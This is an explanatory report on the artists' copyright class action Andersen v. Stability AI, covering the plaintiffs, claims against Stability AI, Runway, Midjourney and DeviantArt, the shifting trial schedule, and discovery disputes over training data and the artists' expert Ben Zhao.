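# Andersen v. Stability AI: the artists' lawsuit over AI image generators and its postponed jury trial

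## The lawsuit, the parties and its stage in December 2026

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is a copyright lawsuit that visual artists brought in January 2023 against companies behind AI image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Judge William Orrick is overseeing the case in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. The artists say the companies copied their work to build the generators without asking or paying. They want to sue as a class, on behalf of themselves and everyone in a similar position.

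The case no longer has a trial date. As late as January 2026, the parties expected a jury trial to begin on April 5, 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), a news item from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports that Orrick issued a new schedule on September 28, 2026. The next major hearing is on September 29, 2027, when Orrick will consider whether the artists may represent a class and whether he can decide some or all of the case without a jury.

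### How the artists came to sue

Sarah Andersen draws *Sarah's Scribbles*, a comic strip about a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. In late 2022 she wrote in a guest essay for the New York Times that far-right groups online had misused her comics. She later found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator then only a few months old, would produce pictures in her style if someone typed her name. A law student writing in JIPEL, New York University's journal of intellectual property and entertainment law, retells the essay and adds that the imitations were imperfect but had the signature elements of her comics.

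Matthew Butterick, a lawyer, designer and programmer, and Joseph Saveri, a class-action litigator, had already sued in November 2022 over GitHub Copilot, a generative AI tool that writes software code. In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, Butterick (2023) wrote that writers, artists and programmers around the world then got in touch, worried about AI systems trained on copyrighted work without consent, credit or pay. On January 13, 2023, the two lawyers filed a complaint for Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. McKernan, of Nashville, paints in watercolor and acryla gouache for galleries and private commissions. Ortiz, a Puerto Rican artist living in San Francisco, has worked on big-budget films, television and video games.

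Money was part of the grievance from the start. "At the end of the day, someone's profiting from my work," McKernan, who was $200 short on rent at the time, told Fortune (2023). Ortiz also took the complaint to a Senate subcommittee, where she testified on July 12, 2023, according to Saveri Law Firm's *About the Case*.

*Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, calls this the first copyright suit against generative AI companies. PayAuthors calls it the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. This narrower description is safer because the same lawyers had sued over Copilot two months earlier.

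Orrick dismissed most of the original complaint in October 2023 and allowed the artists to try again. They filed an amended version on November 29, 2023, with a fourth company, Runway AI, among the defendants and seven more artists among the plaintiffs:

- Grzegorz Rutkowski, who paints lavish fantasy scenes in a classical style
- Gerald Brom, who makes dark, gritty fantasy pictures in traditional media
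- Julia Kaye, who draws three-panel black-and-white comics about moments in her own life
- Gregory Manchess, a painter and illustrator
- Jingna Zhang, a photographer
- Adam Ellis, a cartoonist
- Hawke Southworth, an artist who has since left the list of plaintiffs

McKernan has also left the case. The *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2024), a progress report that both sides filed that December, lists eight plaintiffs: Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Manchess, Brom, Zhang, Kaye and Ellis. It does not explain the two departures. The same eight appear in the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), dated January 13, 2026.

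### The companies and their products

A text-to-image generator makes a new picture from a typed description, called a prompt. The student in JIPEL asked one for a watercolor of Nintendo's Mario eating pizza in Washington Square Park and got it. Most of the generators in this case use a diffusion model. To build one, developers add random visual noise to a huge number of captioned pictures and train the model to remove it. The finished model makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt. The two sides disagree about whether the model retains anything that the law would call a copy of the training pictures.

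The captioned pictures came largely through LAION, a German organization that publishes lists of image links with their captions. The larger of the two lists used, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to the Saveri Law Firm; the smaller is LAION-400M. The lists contain no pictures, so anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B must first download each image from its web address with a downloading tool. Orrick singled out this point as significant in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). It matters because downloading a picture makes a copy of it, so the artists can point to copying by whoever did the training, even if the finished model turns out to contain no copies.

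**Stability AI**, a London company founded by Emad Mostaque, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It also sells access to the model through a web app, DreamStudio. Butterick says that Stability AI funded LAION, which compiled the dataset used to train the model. The artists' claims against the company concern two later versions, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Stable Diffusion XL 1.0.

The artists allege that **Runway AI** trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, or helped train it, and then gave it away through popular websites for programmers. They also allege that Runway built Stable Diffusion into its own products, which it sells as AI Magic Tools.

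**Midjourney**, which David Holz founded in San Francisco in 2021, offers its generator through the chat platform Discord and a web app. The artists allege that it trained its own models on both LAION lists and that it incorporates Stable Diffusion. Holz has described the training material as "a big scrape of the internet". He also posted a list on Discord of some 4,700 artists, including five of the plaintiffs, whose styles the product could produce. That list is the main reason Midjourney faces trademark claims that the other three companies do not.

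**DeviantArt**, unlike the other defendants, was an artists' community for two decades before it offered an image generator. It dates from 2000 and is one of the largest sites where artists post their work. Butterick writes that thousands of the pictures in LAION, and probably far more, came from there. Its product DreamUp is a paid app built around Stable Diffusion. In the 2023 complaint, the artists based their copyright claim against DeviantArt on the allegation that it had copied a finished model and put it inside DreamUp, not on any training by DeviantArt. By January 2026 they were telling the court that discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over evidence, had turned up additional copying by both DeviantArt and Midjourney.

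### Copyright, registration and the claims

In the United States, an artist owns the copyright in an original picture as soon as they draw it on paper or save it as a file. Copyright gives the artist the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it into a "derivative work", distribute copies and display it in public. Anyone else who does any of these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless a defense applies. The most important defense in this case is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying.

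Copyright covers a particular picture and the expression in it, but not a style. Andersen's essay describes a machine drawing in her manner on request, which is better evidence of why she sued than of infringement. Her lawyers use examples of that kind as a sign that her pictures were used in training. Stable Diffusion litigation's *Case updates*, a page that the artists' lawyers keep, shows that they attached sets of prompts and results to the 2023 complaint, along with lists of the plaintiffs' images that appear in LAION-5B and LAION-400M.

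Artists own their copyrights without registering them with the US Copyright Office, but they must register an American work before they can sue for infringement, and the timing affects what money they can recover. According to the 2023 complaint, six of the eight plaintiffs (Andersen, Zhang, Brom, Manchess, Kaye and Ellis) had registered works in LAION-5B before the suit began. Ortiz, who is not among the six, had an individual copyright claim against Runway.

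A copyright registration may protect less of an artist's work than it appears to. Midjourney argued that two of Brom's three registrations covered only text. It also argued that some of Andersen's and Kaye's registrations were for compilations, in which only the new material is protected, and that neither artist had identified that material. Orrick let the claims go ahead because each of these artists had at least one registration that looked valid on its face. He noted in his August 2024 order that nobody disputes that an artist cannot win on an unregistered work or on a registration that covers only text.

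As of December 2026, the case consists of copyright claims against all four companies and claims against only Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The copyright claims include direct infringement, meaning that the company itself did the copying, and induced infringement, meaning that it intentionally encouraged others to infringe.

- **Stability AI:** direct infringement, and induced infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion.
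- **Runway AI:** direct infringement, and induced infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion.
- **DeviantArt:** direct infringement.
- **Midjourney, copyright:** direct infringement, in two counts.
- **Midjourney, false endorsement:** using artists' names in a way likely to make buyers think that the artists approve of the product.
- **Midjourney, trade dress:** imitating the distinctive look by which buyers recognize an artist's work.

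The artists expanded the case in February 2026 with a third amended complaint. MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026) reports that they proposed more classes and named more datasets and products. They ask for damages, lawyers' fees and the destruction, or other reasonable disposal, of the infringing copies. The companies deny that they owe anything.

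### The stages of a civil case and the point this one has reached

An American civil case opens with a **complaint**, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened and which laws it broke. Nothing in it counts as evidence. The artists have filed four versions, in January 2023, November 2023, October 2024 and February 2026.

The defendants may then file a **motion to dismiss**. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favor, and decides whether the facts support a plausible claim. Bare conclusions don't count, and the plaintiffs must show more than a possibility that the defendant broke the law. If the complaint fails, the judge usually lets the plaintiffs amend it, as Orrick did here. In October 2023, only the direct infringement claim against Stability AI over training images survived. In August 2024, after the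 artists had amended their complaint, Orrick allowed all the copyright claims to go forward. When the artists filed their next version, the companies answered it in December 2024 instead of moving to dismiss a third time.

The August 2024 ruling, which JIPEL called a major win for the artists, kept their suit alive, but Orrick had tested no evidence. "Whether plaintiffs will be able to prove their claims is a different matter," he wrote. The artists' own lawyer, Butterick, was also cautious that month, writing in *The end of the beginning* that surviving the motion meant only that his side could start.

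In **discovery**, each side must hand over documents and data the other requests, answer written questions, and produce witnesses for depositions, which are interviews under oath. In this case the data include the generators' training sets and source code. According to the companies, discovery opened on November 21, 2024. The remaining dates on Orrick's schedule concern expert witnesses and motions, so the main exchange of documents and testimony should be over.

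The case has now reached the expert report stage. A judge or jury needs specialists to help them understand what happens inside a machine learning model, so each side hires experts to give written opinions. Opening reports are due on December 8, 2026. The other side's experts then respond, the first experts reply, and lawyers may question all of them until April 12, 2027.

Judge Orrick will next hear argument on two decisions at the September 2027 hearing. One is **class certification**, which determines whether the eight artists may sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The artists estimate that this group numbers in the millions. The companies argue that the differences between individual artists' claims would outweigh what they have in common. The eight can still pursue their own claims if Orrick sides with the companies. If he certifies a class, the result will also bind many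 people who took no part in the case.

At **summary judgment**, Orrick decides issues on which no material fact is in real dispute. Either side may ask for such a ruling on all or part of the case. He cannot use it to choose between two credible experts who disagree about what a model stores, because weighing witnesses is the jury's job. But if only a legal question remains, he can answer it and end the claim without a trial. He has already deferred several questions to this stage, including whether Stable Diffusion contains the artists' works in some form.

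Any claims that survive go to a **jury trial**. The artists asked for a jury in their original *Complaint*, and in January 2026 they expected a trial to take 14 days. The jurors would decide the disputed facts, whether each company is liable, and the amount of damages. The judge would decide what evidence they may hear, explain the law to them, and decide whether to order the companies to destroy copies or stop using them. The US Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that a jury may find the facts underlying a fair use defense, but the judge makes the final decision on whether the use is fair.

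The old schedule set the trial five months after the summary judgment hearing. The same gap after September 29, 2027 would put the trial around the start of March 2028, if anything remains for a jury to decide.

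## How the trial date moved from September 2026 to no date at all

The court confirmed a trial date more than 21 months after the artists sued, and that date stood for less than two years. Two orders in 2026 account for much of the change.

| Date of decision | What the court did | Main hearing | Jury trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 8, 2023 | Postponed the first scheduling conference and suspended part of discovery | None | None |
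| October 29, 2024 | Set a schedule that ran through trial | November 4, 2026 | April 5, 2027 |
| Spring 2025 | Changed the interim discovery deadlines | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| February 2026 | Moved the deadlines back by about three months | February 17, 2027 | Unclear |
| September 28, 2026 | Set the current schedule | September 29, 2027 | None |
| October 6, 2026 | Refused extra time for one kind of written question | Unchanged | None |

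### The long pause before discovery

Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt moved to dismiss the first complaint in April 2023. At a hearing that July, Orrick said he was "inclined to dismiss almost everything" but would let the artists try again. The companies then asked him to postpone the first scheduling conference and halt discovery until he ruled.

The judge gave them part of what they wanted. His August 8 order moved the conference to September 19 and suspended the discovery duties of Midjourney and DeviantArt, according to the September 2023 *Joint Case Management Statement* from the artists and Stability AI. Stability AI still had to begin discovery because he expected to keep Andersen's claim that it had copied her pictures. By September 12, neither side had served any discovery requests.

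Orrick's October 2023 ruling, the artists' new complaint and a second round of motions took up most of the following year. In August 2024 Butterick wrote that the case had been on hold for more than 18 months. The companies had asked for the pause, but Orrick had reason to grant it because the artists' first complaint was weak. This early delay lasted almost twice as long as the 2026 postponements combined.

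### September 8, 2026 and the order that replaced it

The September 2026 trial date comes from the student's JIPEL article on the August 2024 ruling, but the article cites no order for it. If Orrick did set that date, he probably did so between mid-August and late October 2024. Before then, the case was making little progress, and Butterick was still saying his side could now seek a path to trial. The date could also have come from a proposed timetable that Orrick never adopted.

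In either case it had no force after October 29, 2024. In an order of that day, number 240 on the court's docket, Orrick set the trial for April 5, 2027. The parties described the order in their December 2024 *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report*. The two sides had agreed on the earlier deadlines, up to the last briefs on the main motions, and he adopted those. He also set three later dates:

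- November 4, 2026, for the hearing on class certification and summary judgment
- March 1, 2027, for the pretrial conference, a final meeting to prepare for trial
- April 5, 2027, for the trial itself

The same filing lists the trial date in one place as April 2, which looks like a mistake. April 2, 2027 is a Friday, and both the court's entry and the parties' January 2026 filing list April 5.

This information was easy to find. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 39 copyright lawsuits v. AI (Feb. 18, 2025)* (2025) reproduced the court's entry, including the courtroom and the 8:30 start time. Yet a list of AI lawsuits by fdaudens, a staff member at the AI company Hugging Face, still gave the trial date as September 2026 and linked to the JIPEL article as its source. That list includes a ruling of June 25, 2025, so the trial date was at least eight months out of date when it appeared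 there. It also conflicted with the new schedule, because a trial on September 8, 2026 would have come eight weeks before the hearing on whether the case needed a trial.

### A late start and a small adjustment

In his October 2024 order, Orrick also lifted the stay on discovery, assuming the artists' next complaint would not add claims. Two days later, they filed a complaint that repeated their Digital Millennium Copyright Act claims, which he had already dismissed for good. They wanted to preserve those claims in case an appeals court changed the law. The companies objected, and the artists withdrew the claims on November 21. According to the companies, discovery opened only then, three weeks late.

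Three weeks mattered little because the parties had until March 13, 2026 to finish fact discovery (documents, data and ordinary witnesses) and until July 17, 2026 to finish expert discovery. The slow pace afterward mattered more. On April 24, 2025, five months into discovery, lawyers for both sides filed a *Joint Status Report* (2025) with Lisa Cisneros, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the case. Nobody had yet produced any documents, and the lawyers were still discussing which training data the companies would hand over and in what format.

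The parties jointly asked to move the deadline for producing most documents from July 25 to October 3, 2025, and the deadline for listing documents withheld as privileged from August 26 to October 31. They did not ask to change the end of fact discovery or any later date.

The companies also wanted three extra cut-offs, to avoid a scramble near the end:

- July 16, 2025, for new document requests
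- September 15, 2025, for notices to question company representatives, with a limit of ten topics per company
- February 13, 2026, for notices of any remaining depositions and for subpoenas

The artists called these limits unnecessary. They argued that lawyers in a technical case need to see the first documents before they know what else to ask for.

The court changed the schedule soon afterward, but the companies seem to have won only the last of the three dates. The timetable that both sides gave Orrick the following January includes February 13, 2026, but not the July or September dates, and the artists served document requests and deposition notices after those two dates had passed. The hearing and trial dates did not change.

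### Why the artists asked for more time in January 2026

Orrick had raised the possibility of an extension himself. In August 2025, he upheld a ruling that barred the artists' chosen expert, the computer scientist Ben Zhao, from seeing the companies' most confidential material. In that order, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he told the parties to propose a new schedule if the artists had good cause for needing time for another expert.

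More than four months later, on the January 12, 2026 deadline for changing their complaint, the artists asked permission to file a third amended version. On a call that day, they told the companies' lawyers they would seek four more months. Both sides set out their positions the next day in a *Joint Case Management Statement*.

The artists gave three reasons. Their new complaint relied on evidence of further copying from discovery. They were struggling to find a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify. They also needed more time to investigate new and complicated technology at four companies.

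All four companies opposed the extension, calling the request "improper, untimely, and unnecessary" and blaming any slow progress on "Plaintiffs' delay alone". Runway, which gave the most detail, said it had answered document requests that the artists served in August and October 2025, but that the artists waited until December 1 to discuss them. According to Runway, the artists' lawyers then refused to discuss the substance at two meetings, and Runway heard nothing more about it after December 12. Runway also said it could not get dates for the artists' depositions. The artists disputed this account, saying they had answered on time and in good faith and were still coordinating the calendars of eight people in several time zones.

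The companies have a point about timing, because the artists had known since August that they might need another expert, and Orrick had told them what to do about it. But the artists weren't solely responsible for the delay. In January, DeviantArt was still reviewing the files of four more people under a December court order, and Midjourney was still producing documents. Stability AI and the artists were arguing over how to make sense of its training data. With two months of fact discovery left, both sides were still arranging depositions.

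In February Orrick gave the artists most of what they asked for. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that he moved the deadlines back by about three months and the hearing from November 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027. His decision suggests that he accepted the need for more time, but it does not settle who caused the delay.

### The current schedule

The artists asked again later in the year, and on September 28, 2026, Orrick granted their motion over Stability AI's opposition. PayAuthors mentions no opposition from the other three companies, all of which had spoken against an extension in January. Its summary of the order, which is number 764 on the docket, gives these deadlines:

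| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Opening expert reports | December 8, 2026 (previously October 9) |
| Responsive expert reports | January 25, 2027 |
| Reply expert reports | March 11, 2027 |
| End of expert discovery | April 12, 2027 |
| Motions for class certification and summary judgment | June 17, 2027 |
| Briefs opposing those motions | July 29, 2027 |
| Reply briefs | September 3, 2027 |
| Hearing on both kinds of motion | September 29, 2027 |
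| Trial | No date |

The parties may agree to change some of these dates, but not the date for opening reports, the reply date or the hearing. The "reply date" is probably September 3, when the last briefs before the hearing reach Orrick, though PayAuthors' wording could also fit the expert replies in March.

Orrick warned, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances" (postponements). The two sides soon asked him to approve an agreement giving them still more time for contention interrogatories, which are written questions that require a party to spell out the facts behind its claims or defenses. He refused on October 6, eight days after the new schedule. Judges often approve such requests when nobody objects, so the refusal is some evidence that he means to hold the September 2027 date. But a federal judge can always change a schedule for good cause, and Orrick wrote only about what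 he expected.

### When the April 2027 date disappeared

The parties still listed the trial date in their joint statement of January 13, 2026, but it was gone by September 28. Orrick most likely removed it in his February order. Once the hearing had moved to February 17, 2027, only 12 days remained before the scheduled pretrial conference and 47 before the trial. In that time, Orrick would have had to decide class certification and the summary judgment motions while both sides prepared for a trial that his rulings might narrow or cancel. Still, he could have kept the April trial date in February and removed it later.

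PayAuthors calls the September 2026 order the second extension of roughly three months that year, but February 17 to September 29, 2027 is 224 days, or more than seven months.

An intervening order would explain the difference, and the expert deadlines suggest there was one. Before the September order, opening expert reports were due on October 9, 2026. If the hearing had still been on February 17, 2027, the parties would have had 131 days for two more rounds of expert reports, questioning of the experts, three rounds of briefs and the judge's reading. The current schedule allows 295 days for the same work. It is more likely that Orrick had already moved the hearing to the middle of 2027, perhaps late June, and that the September order added three months.

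If so, he probably did it after April. A comparison of schedules by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) late that month still listed the hearing for February 17. This is weak evidence, because the blog had been slow to update its lists before. Its March post, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), listed the hearing for November 4, 2026, although the blog had reported the change in February. An intermediate order would also be hard to reconcile with PayAuthors' count of two extensions, unless PayAuthors left out a change that the parties had agreed on.

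The docket had so many filings that such an order could go unnoticed. The joint statement of January 13, 2026, three years to the day after the suit began, was number 379. By September 28 the count had reached 764, so the docket had grown more in those eight and a half months than in the previous three years, even as the trial was pushed back.

### A rough estimate of the earliest trial

The October 2024 schedule set the trial 152 days after the hearing. The same gap under the current schedule would put the trial on February 28, 2028, though no order sets that date. Orrick could choose a shorter gap, but several things could make it longer.

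The estimated trial date depends partly on how long Judge Orrick takes to rule on summary judgment. ChatGPT Is Eating the World allows about two months between the hearing and the decision, based on two 2025 rulings about training AI on books. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* took 39 days and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* took 54. Orrick took 96 days to rule on the second round of motions to dismiss in this case, from the hearing on May 8, 2024 to his decision on August 12. At that speed he would decide the 2027 motions in early January 2028, eight weeks before the estimated trial date. He will also have more to decide than he did in 2024, since he must weigh evidence about four companies' products as well as the request for a class.

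If Orrick certifies a class that seeks damages, its members must normally receive notice and a chance to leave the class before trial, which could take months for a class as large as the artists expect. The losing side may also ask the appeals court to review the certification decision immediately. The request does not automatically stop the case, but either court can pause it while the appeal is pending.

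For these reasons, the trial will probably start later than the end of February 2028. Even if Orrick meets that date, Getty Images' separate suit against Stability AI could reach a jury first, since the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case sets the trial for January 18, 2028.

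## Disputes over training data, source code and an expert witness

The artists depend on discovery more than the companies do, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence of how they built their image generators. The LAION lists contain links to the artists' pictures, but the links do not prove that Stability AI or Midjourney downloaded those pictures. To win a claim over training, an artist has to show that a particular company copied a particular registered work, and connect that copy to one of the models in the case.

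The artists also claim that a trained model is an infringing copy of their works, and that distributing the model distributes the works. Both theories depend on whether the AI systems contain the works in some form, as JIPEL noted in its account of Orrick's August 2024 ruling. The artists cannot determine this from the training data alone, so they also need access to the models and their source code, and an expert who can interpret them.

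The companies need to know what the artists own, what they earn and, in Midjourney's case, exactly which "look" each artist claims as trade dress. DeviantArt sent the artists 49 document requests in November 2025. Runway asked Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros to order the production of what Andersen and Zhang had handed over in a separate copyright suit against Google.

### What the two sides had handed over by January 2026

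The parties listed their production so far in their January 2026 *Joint Case Management Statement*:

| Party | Documents | Pages | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | 4,512 | 20,282 | About 100 terabytes |
| Runway AI | 22,984 | 167,486 | More than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B |
| Midjourney | 4,944 | 79,257 | Hard drives and access through Google Cloud |
| DeviantArt | 1,530 | 6,145 | None |
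| The eight artists together | More than 24,600 | 180,368 | Not applicable |

The eight artists had produced more pages than any of the companies. Runway accounted for about two-thirds of the companies' documents. It says its 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data are all it has. Runway and Midjourney had also opened the source code of the models at issue for inspection.

The number of pages a company produces is a poor guide to what it knows, because the count depends on whose files it searches and for which words. According to the parties' October 2025 *Joint Status Report*, Stability AI agreed to search the files of seven people (called "custodians" in legal terms), Runway and Midjourney six each, and DeviantArt four.

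The artists objected to DeviantArt's short list of custodians, which included only its chief executive, its technology and revenue chiefs and its head of AI. By December 3, 2025, the company had produced only 428 documents. The artists wanted to add a product lead, a machine learning engineer, the head of data and a vice president of engineering. In a joint letter to Cisneros, *Andersen, et al v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), they argued that senior executives may not know the day-to-day work and that colleagues often write to each other without copying their boss. They said the product lead had joined discussions about typing artists' names, such as "Rutkowski", into prompts. They also said the engineer had worked on training runs with LAION data and on CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with text, and that this work had shaped how DreamUp responded to prompts.

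DeviantArt replied that the only claim against it concerned DreamUp, and that the engineer had never worked on that product. It said the product lead's useful documents would already be in his managers' files. It also quoted Orrick's finding that the artists had admitted DeviantArt played no part in gathering data for Stable Diffusion or training it. As a compromise, it offered the head of data and the vice president, while maintaining that neither was relevant. The two sides also disagreed about the order governing electronic documents. The artists thought it entitled them to twelve custodians per company without further justification, while DeviantArt thought they had to justify each new custodian.

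Cisneros ruled on December 12. By January, DeviantArt was reviewing the files of four new custodians, so the artists apparently got all the custodians they had requested.

The artists had already drawn on earlier documents in January 2026, when they asked to amend their complaint to include allegations that DeviantArt had used registered works by Zhang. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Plaintiffs seek leave to file 3rd amended complaint* (2026) quotes their explanation that the defendants' own documents "reveal additional infringement". Many of those documents had arrived on the October 2025 deadline for producing most of them. If the artists are right about what the documents contain, DeviantArt's argument that only DreamUp mattered was too narrow. The new allegations entered the case with the February 2026 complaint, but no judge or jury has yet decided whether they are true.

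### Stability AI's unlabeled files

The April 2025 timetable set a May 21 deadline for producing most of the training data. Eight months after the deadline, Stability AI and the artists had agreed on a format but were still arguing about how to navigate the data.

Stability AI had given the artists access to about 100 terabytes of data in an Amazon storage account. The account held more than 260,000 files, with no manifest listing what was in them. The files average a little under 400 megabytes each, far more than an ordinary web picture, so many of them are probably bundles of images.

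At a meeting on December 2, 2025, the artists asked for the "roadmap" they believe Stability AI uses to navigate the files, and for any documents explaining which files belonged to which model, dataset or training process. By the artists' account, Stability AI confirmed that it normally keeps the data this way but refused to provide the roadmap without a new request. The artists said their existing requests already covered it.

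Stability AI told Orrick that it had produced the data as the company ordinarily keeps it, and that this was enough. It denied that the existing requests covered a roadmap.

Stability AI has the better argument about the form of the data. The federal rules generally let a party produce electronic files as it ordinarily maintains them and don't require it to write a guide for its opponent. But the artists were asking for documents they thought already existed. If Stability AI has a record of which files it used to train Stable Diffusion XL 1.0, that record is ordinary evidence, and the company should have had to produce it in response to a clearly worded new request. With two months of fact discovery left, the artists might have done better to send one at once than to argue about the old requests.

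Without such a record, the artists could find one of Rutkowski's paintings among the 100 terabytes and still not know whether Stability AI had used it for Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 or neither. They could try to work this out from the source code or question the company's representatives under oath. By mid-January 2026, neither side had asked Cisneros to rule on the roadmap, and it is unclear how the disagreement ended.

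### Midjourney's other training data

In November 2024 the artists asked Midjourney for every dataset it had used to train its models. Midjourney objected that the complaint named only the LAION lists, and that the data ran to petabytes, each roughly equal to 500 billion pages of text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025) reports that the artists took the dispute to Cisneros two days after Disney sued Midjourney.

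Cisneros sided with Midjourney on June 27, 2025, in the court's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025). The artists had argued that their case was about whether Midjourney copied registered artwork, wherever it got the copy. She found their complaint narrower, because one of the two copyright counts against Midjourney concerned works in LAION-400M and the other concerned works in LAION-5B. The artists blamed inconsistent drafting, but she was not persuaded. She would not let them use discovery to look for claims they had not made.

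The artists also wanted the full collection because they expected Midjourney to argue that their pictures were such a tiny part of its training data that any copying was fair use. Cisneros replied that they had misread the law, since the relevant fair use factor compares the amount copied with the whole of the artist's work, not with the company's training set. If the artists only needed to know how much other data Midjourney had, and perhaps where it came from, they could ask in writing without collecting petabytes of pictures.

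She found no link to the trademark claims either. Whether Midjourney's list of artists falsely implied their endorsement does not depend on what was in its training data. The trade dress claim requires comparing the artists' works with the images Midjourney produces.

The artists lost the motion, but part of Cisneros's reasoning is useful to them. If Orrick takes the same view of that factor, Midjourney cannot use it to excuse copying an entire painting on the grounds that it also copied billions of other pictures. Orrick is free to disagree, since Cisneros was deciding only what Midjourney had to hand over.

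She also left the artists free to ask again if they could "concretely articulate" how the content of the other datasets, as opposed to their size or sources, would help them rebut a fair use defense. She had ruled on the claims as then pleaded, so the artists could also change them. Their February 2026 complaint names more datasets, which gives them a new argument for relevance but does not automatically entitle them to everything Midjourney used.

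### Which LAION pictures Midjourney kept

Even for the LAION data, the artists need to know what Midjourney did after it obtained the lists. Midjourney said in a written answer that it had filtered both lists "to prepare a dataset of desirable images for use in training". This admission helps the artists because it confirms that Midjourney used LAION data. But a picture's presence in LAION-5B does not prove that Midjourney trained a model on it, because the filtering may have removed it.

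In August 2025 the artists asked for more detail about the filters. Midjourney agreed to add what it could identify and sent a fuller answer in September. The two sides met three more times before setting out their positions in a December 17 letter (*Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, 2025). The artists wanted the name, origin and purpose of each filter, the datasets and model versions it was used on, and the threshold at which it kept or rejected an image.

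The artists argued that Midjourney's choice of "desirable" pictures could show that it deliberately sought out high-quality copyrighted art, which would bear on intent and fair use. They were most concerned about a filter for watermarks, which artists put on pictures to show who owns them. They said Midjourney used the filter to identify pictures that were probably copyrighted and then trained on them anyway. They also claimed that every round of filtering makes another copy of the pictures, which would be a further infringement even if Midjourney later discarded a picture.

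Midjourney called the artists' account of the watermark filter "exactly wrong". Most of its explanation is redacted in the public version of the letter, but the company seems to have said that it used the filters to keep certain kinds of pictures out of the training data. If so, the filters could help Midjourney's case on intent, but they could also make it harder for an artist with watermarked pictures to prove that the company trained on them.

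Midjourney's main objection was procedural. The artists had asked it to describe "the process by which You train AI Image Models", and the question never used the word "filter". Midjourney said it would answer a new question about filters if the artists sent one. That reading seems too literal, because the question expressly covered data acquisition and the stage before training, both of which include choosing the pictures. Midjourney's objection to giving the thresholds and history of each filter is stronger, since a general question about training doesn't obviously call for that much detail.

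That same week, Midjourney asked Cisneros to make the artists say more about the trade dress they were claiming, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Andersen, Midjourney ask Magistrate Judge to resolve 2 disputes* (2025). Both requests were still pending in mid-January. Later in 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that Cisneros had ordered Midjourney to answer further questions. The questions may concern the filters, but they are all blacked out in the public copy of her order.

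### Witnesses, customers and incomes

Cisneros had limited depositions early in discovery. The artists wanted to question 60 of the companies' witnesses, and she allowed 30, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros order re ESI and deposition protocol* (2025). The court's *Stipulated Order Entering Deposition Protocol* (2025) lets the artists divide the 30 among the four companies as they like. Former employees, outsiders and experts do not count toward the limit. The artists may also question each company's official representatives for up to 13 hours in all. The companies together may question each artist once. The normal limit for one witness is seven hours.

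The artists had asked Stability AI for a list of its enterprise customers, and in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Cisneros ordered the company to answer by April 15. *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen's discovery request* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the ruling. Stability AI had objected that the list was highly sensitive commercial information. Cisneros wrote that it could bear on fair use, because that defense depends partly on how commercial the copying is and how it affects the market for the originals. She also found that the case's confidentiality rules could protect the names and that Stability AI had not shown that compiling them would be a serious burden.

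Cisneros added that fair use law is unsettled for generative AI, so she did not want to limit the artists' theories too early. Nine months before, she had been less receptive to the artists' arguments about Midjourney's other training data. That data ran to petabytes of pictures, and the artists had not explained how it bore on the defense, as they could for the much smaller customer list.

In November 2026 Cisneros ordered each artist to tell the companies all their art-related income from January 2020 through 2025, broken down by source, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The artists must write out the answer rather than just point to records, but she refused to make them hand over their tax returns. The period begins more than two and a half years before Stable Diffusion's release, so both sides can compare incomes before and after it, though even a sharp fall would not by itself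 prove that the generators caused it.

### The artists' expert, Ben Zhao

The artists' lawyers need an expert to interpret the training data and source code. They chose Ben Zhao, a computer science professor at the University of Chicago who leads the Glaze Project, which makes tools to protect artists from generative AI. Two of these tools are Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze makes subtle changes to a digital picture so that a model cannot accurately imitate the artist's style. Nightshade changes a picture so that models trained on it make mistakes. Zhao gives the example of a model that draws a leather purse when someone asks for a cow.

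All four companies objected to showing Zhao their most sensitive material. A protective order lets each side mark documents as "attorneys' eyes only" and source code as highly confidential, and object to the other side showing them to an expert. If a party objects, the judge weighs the risk of harm from disclosure against the other side's need to use that expert, and the order requires the objecting party to prove that the risk is greater.

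At a hearing on June 10, 2025, the companies' lawyer called Zhao a "functional competitor" who had made software to "sabotage" their products, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *Stability AI, Others Fear Artists' Expert Might Use Their Info*. The companies feared that he could use their code to make his tools more damaging. Cisneros called the issue a "difficult question", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

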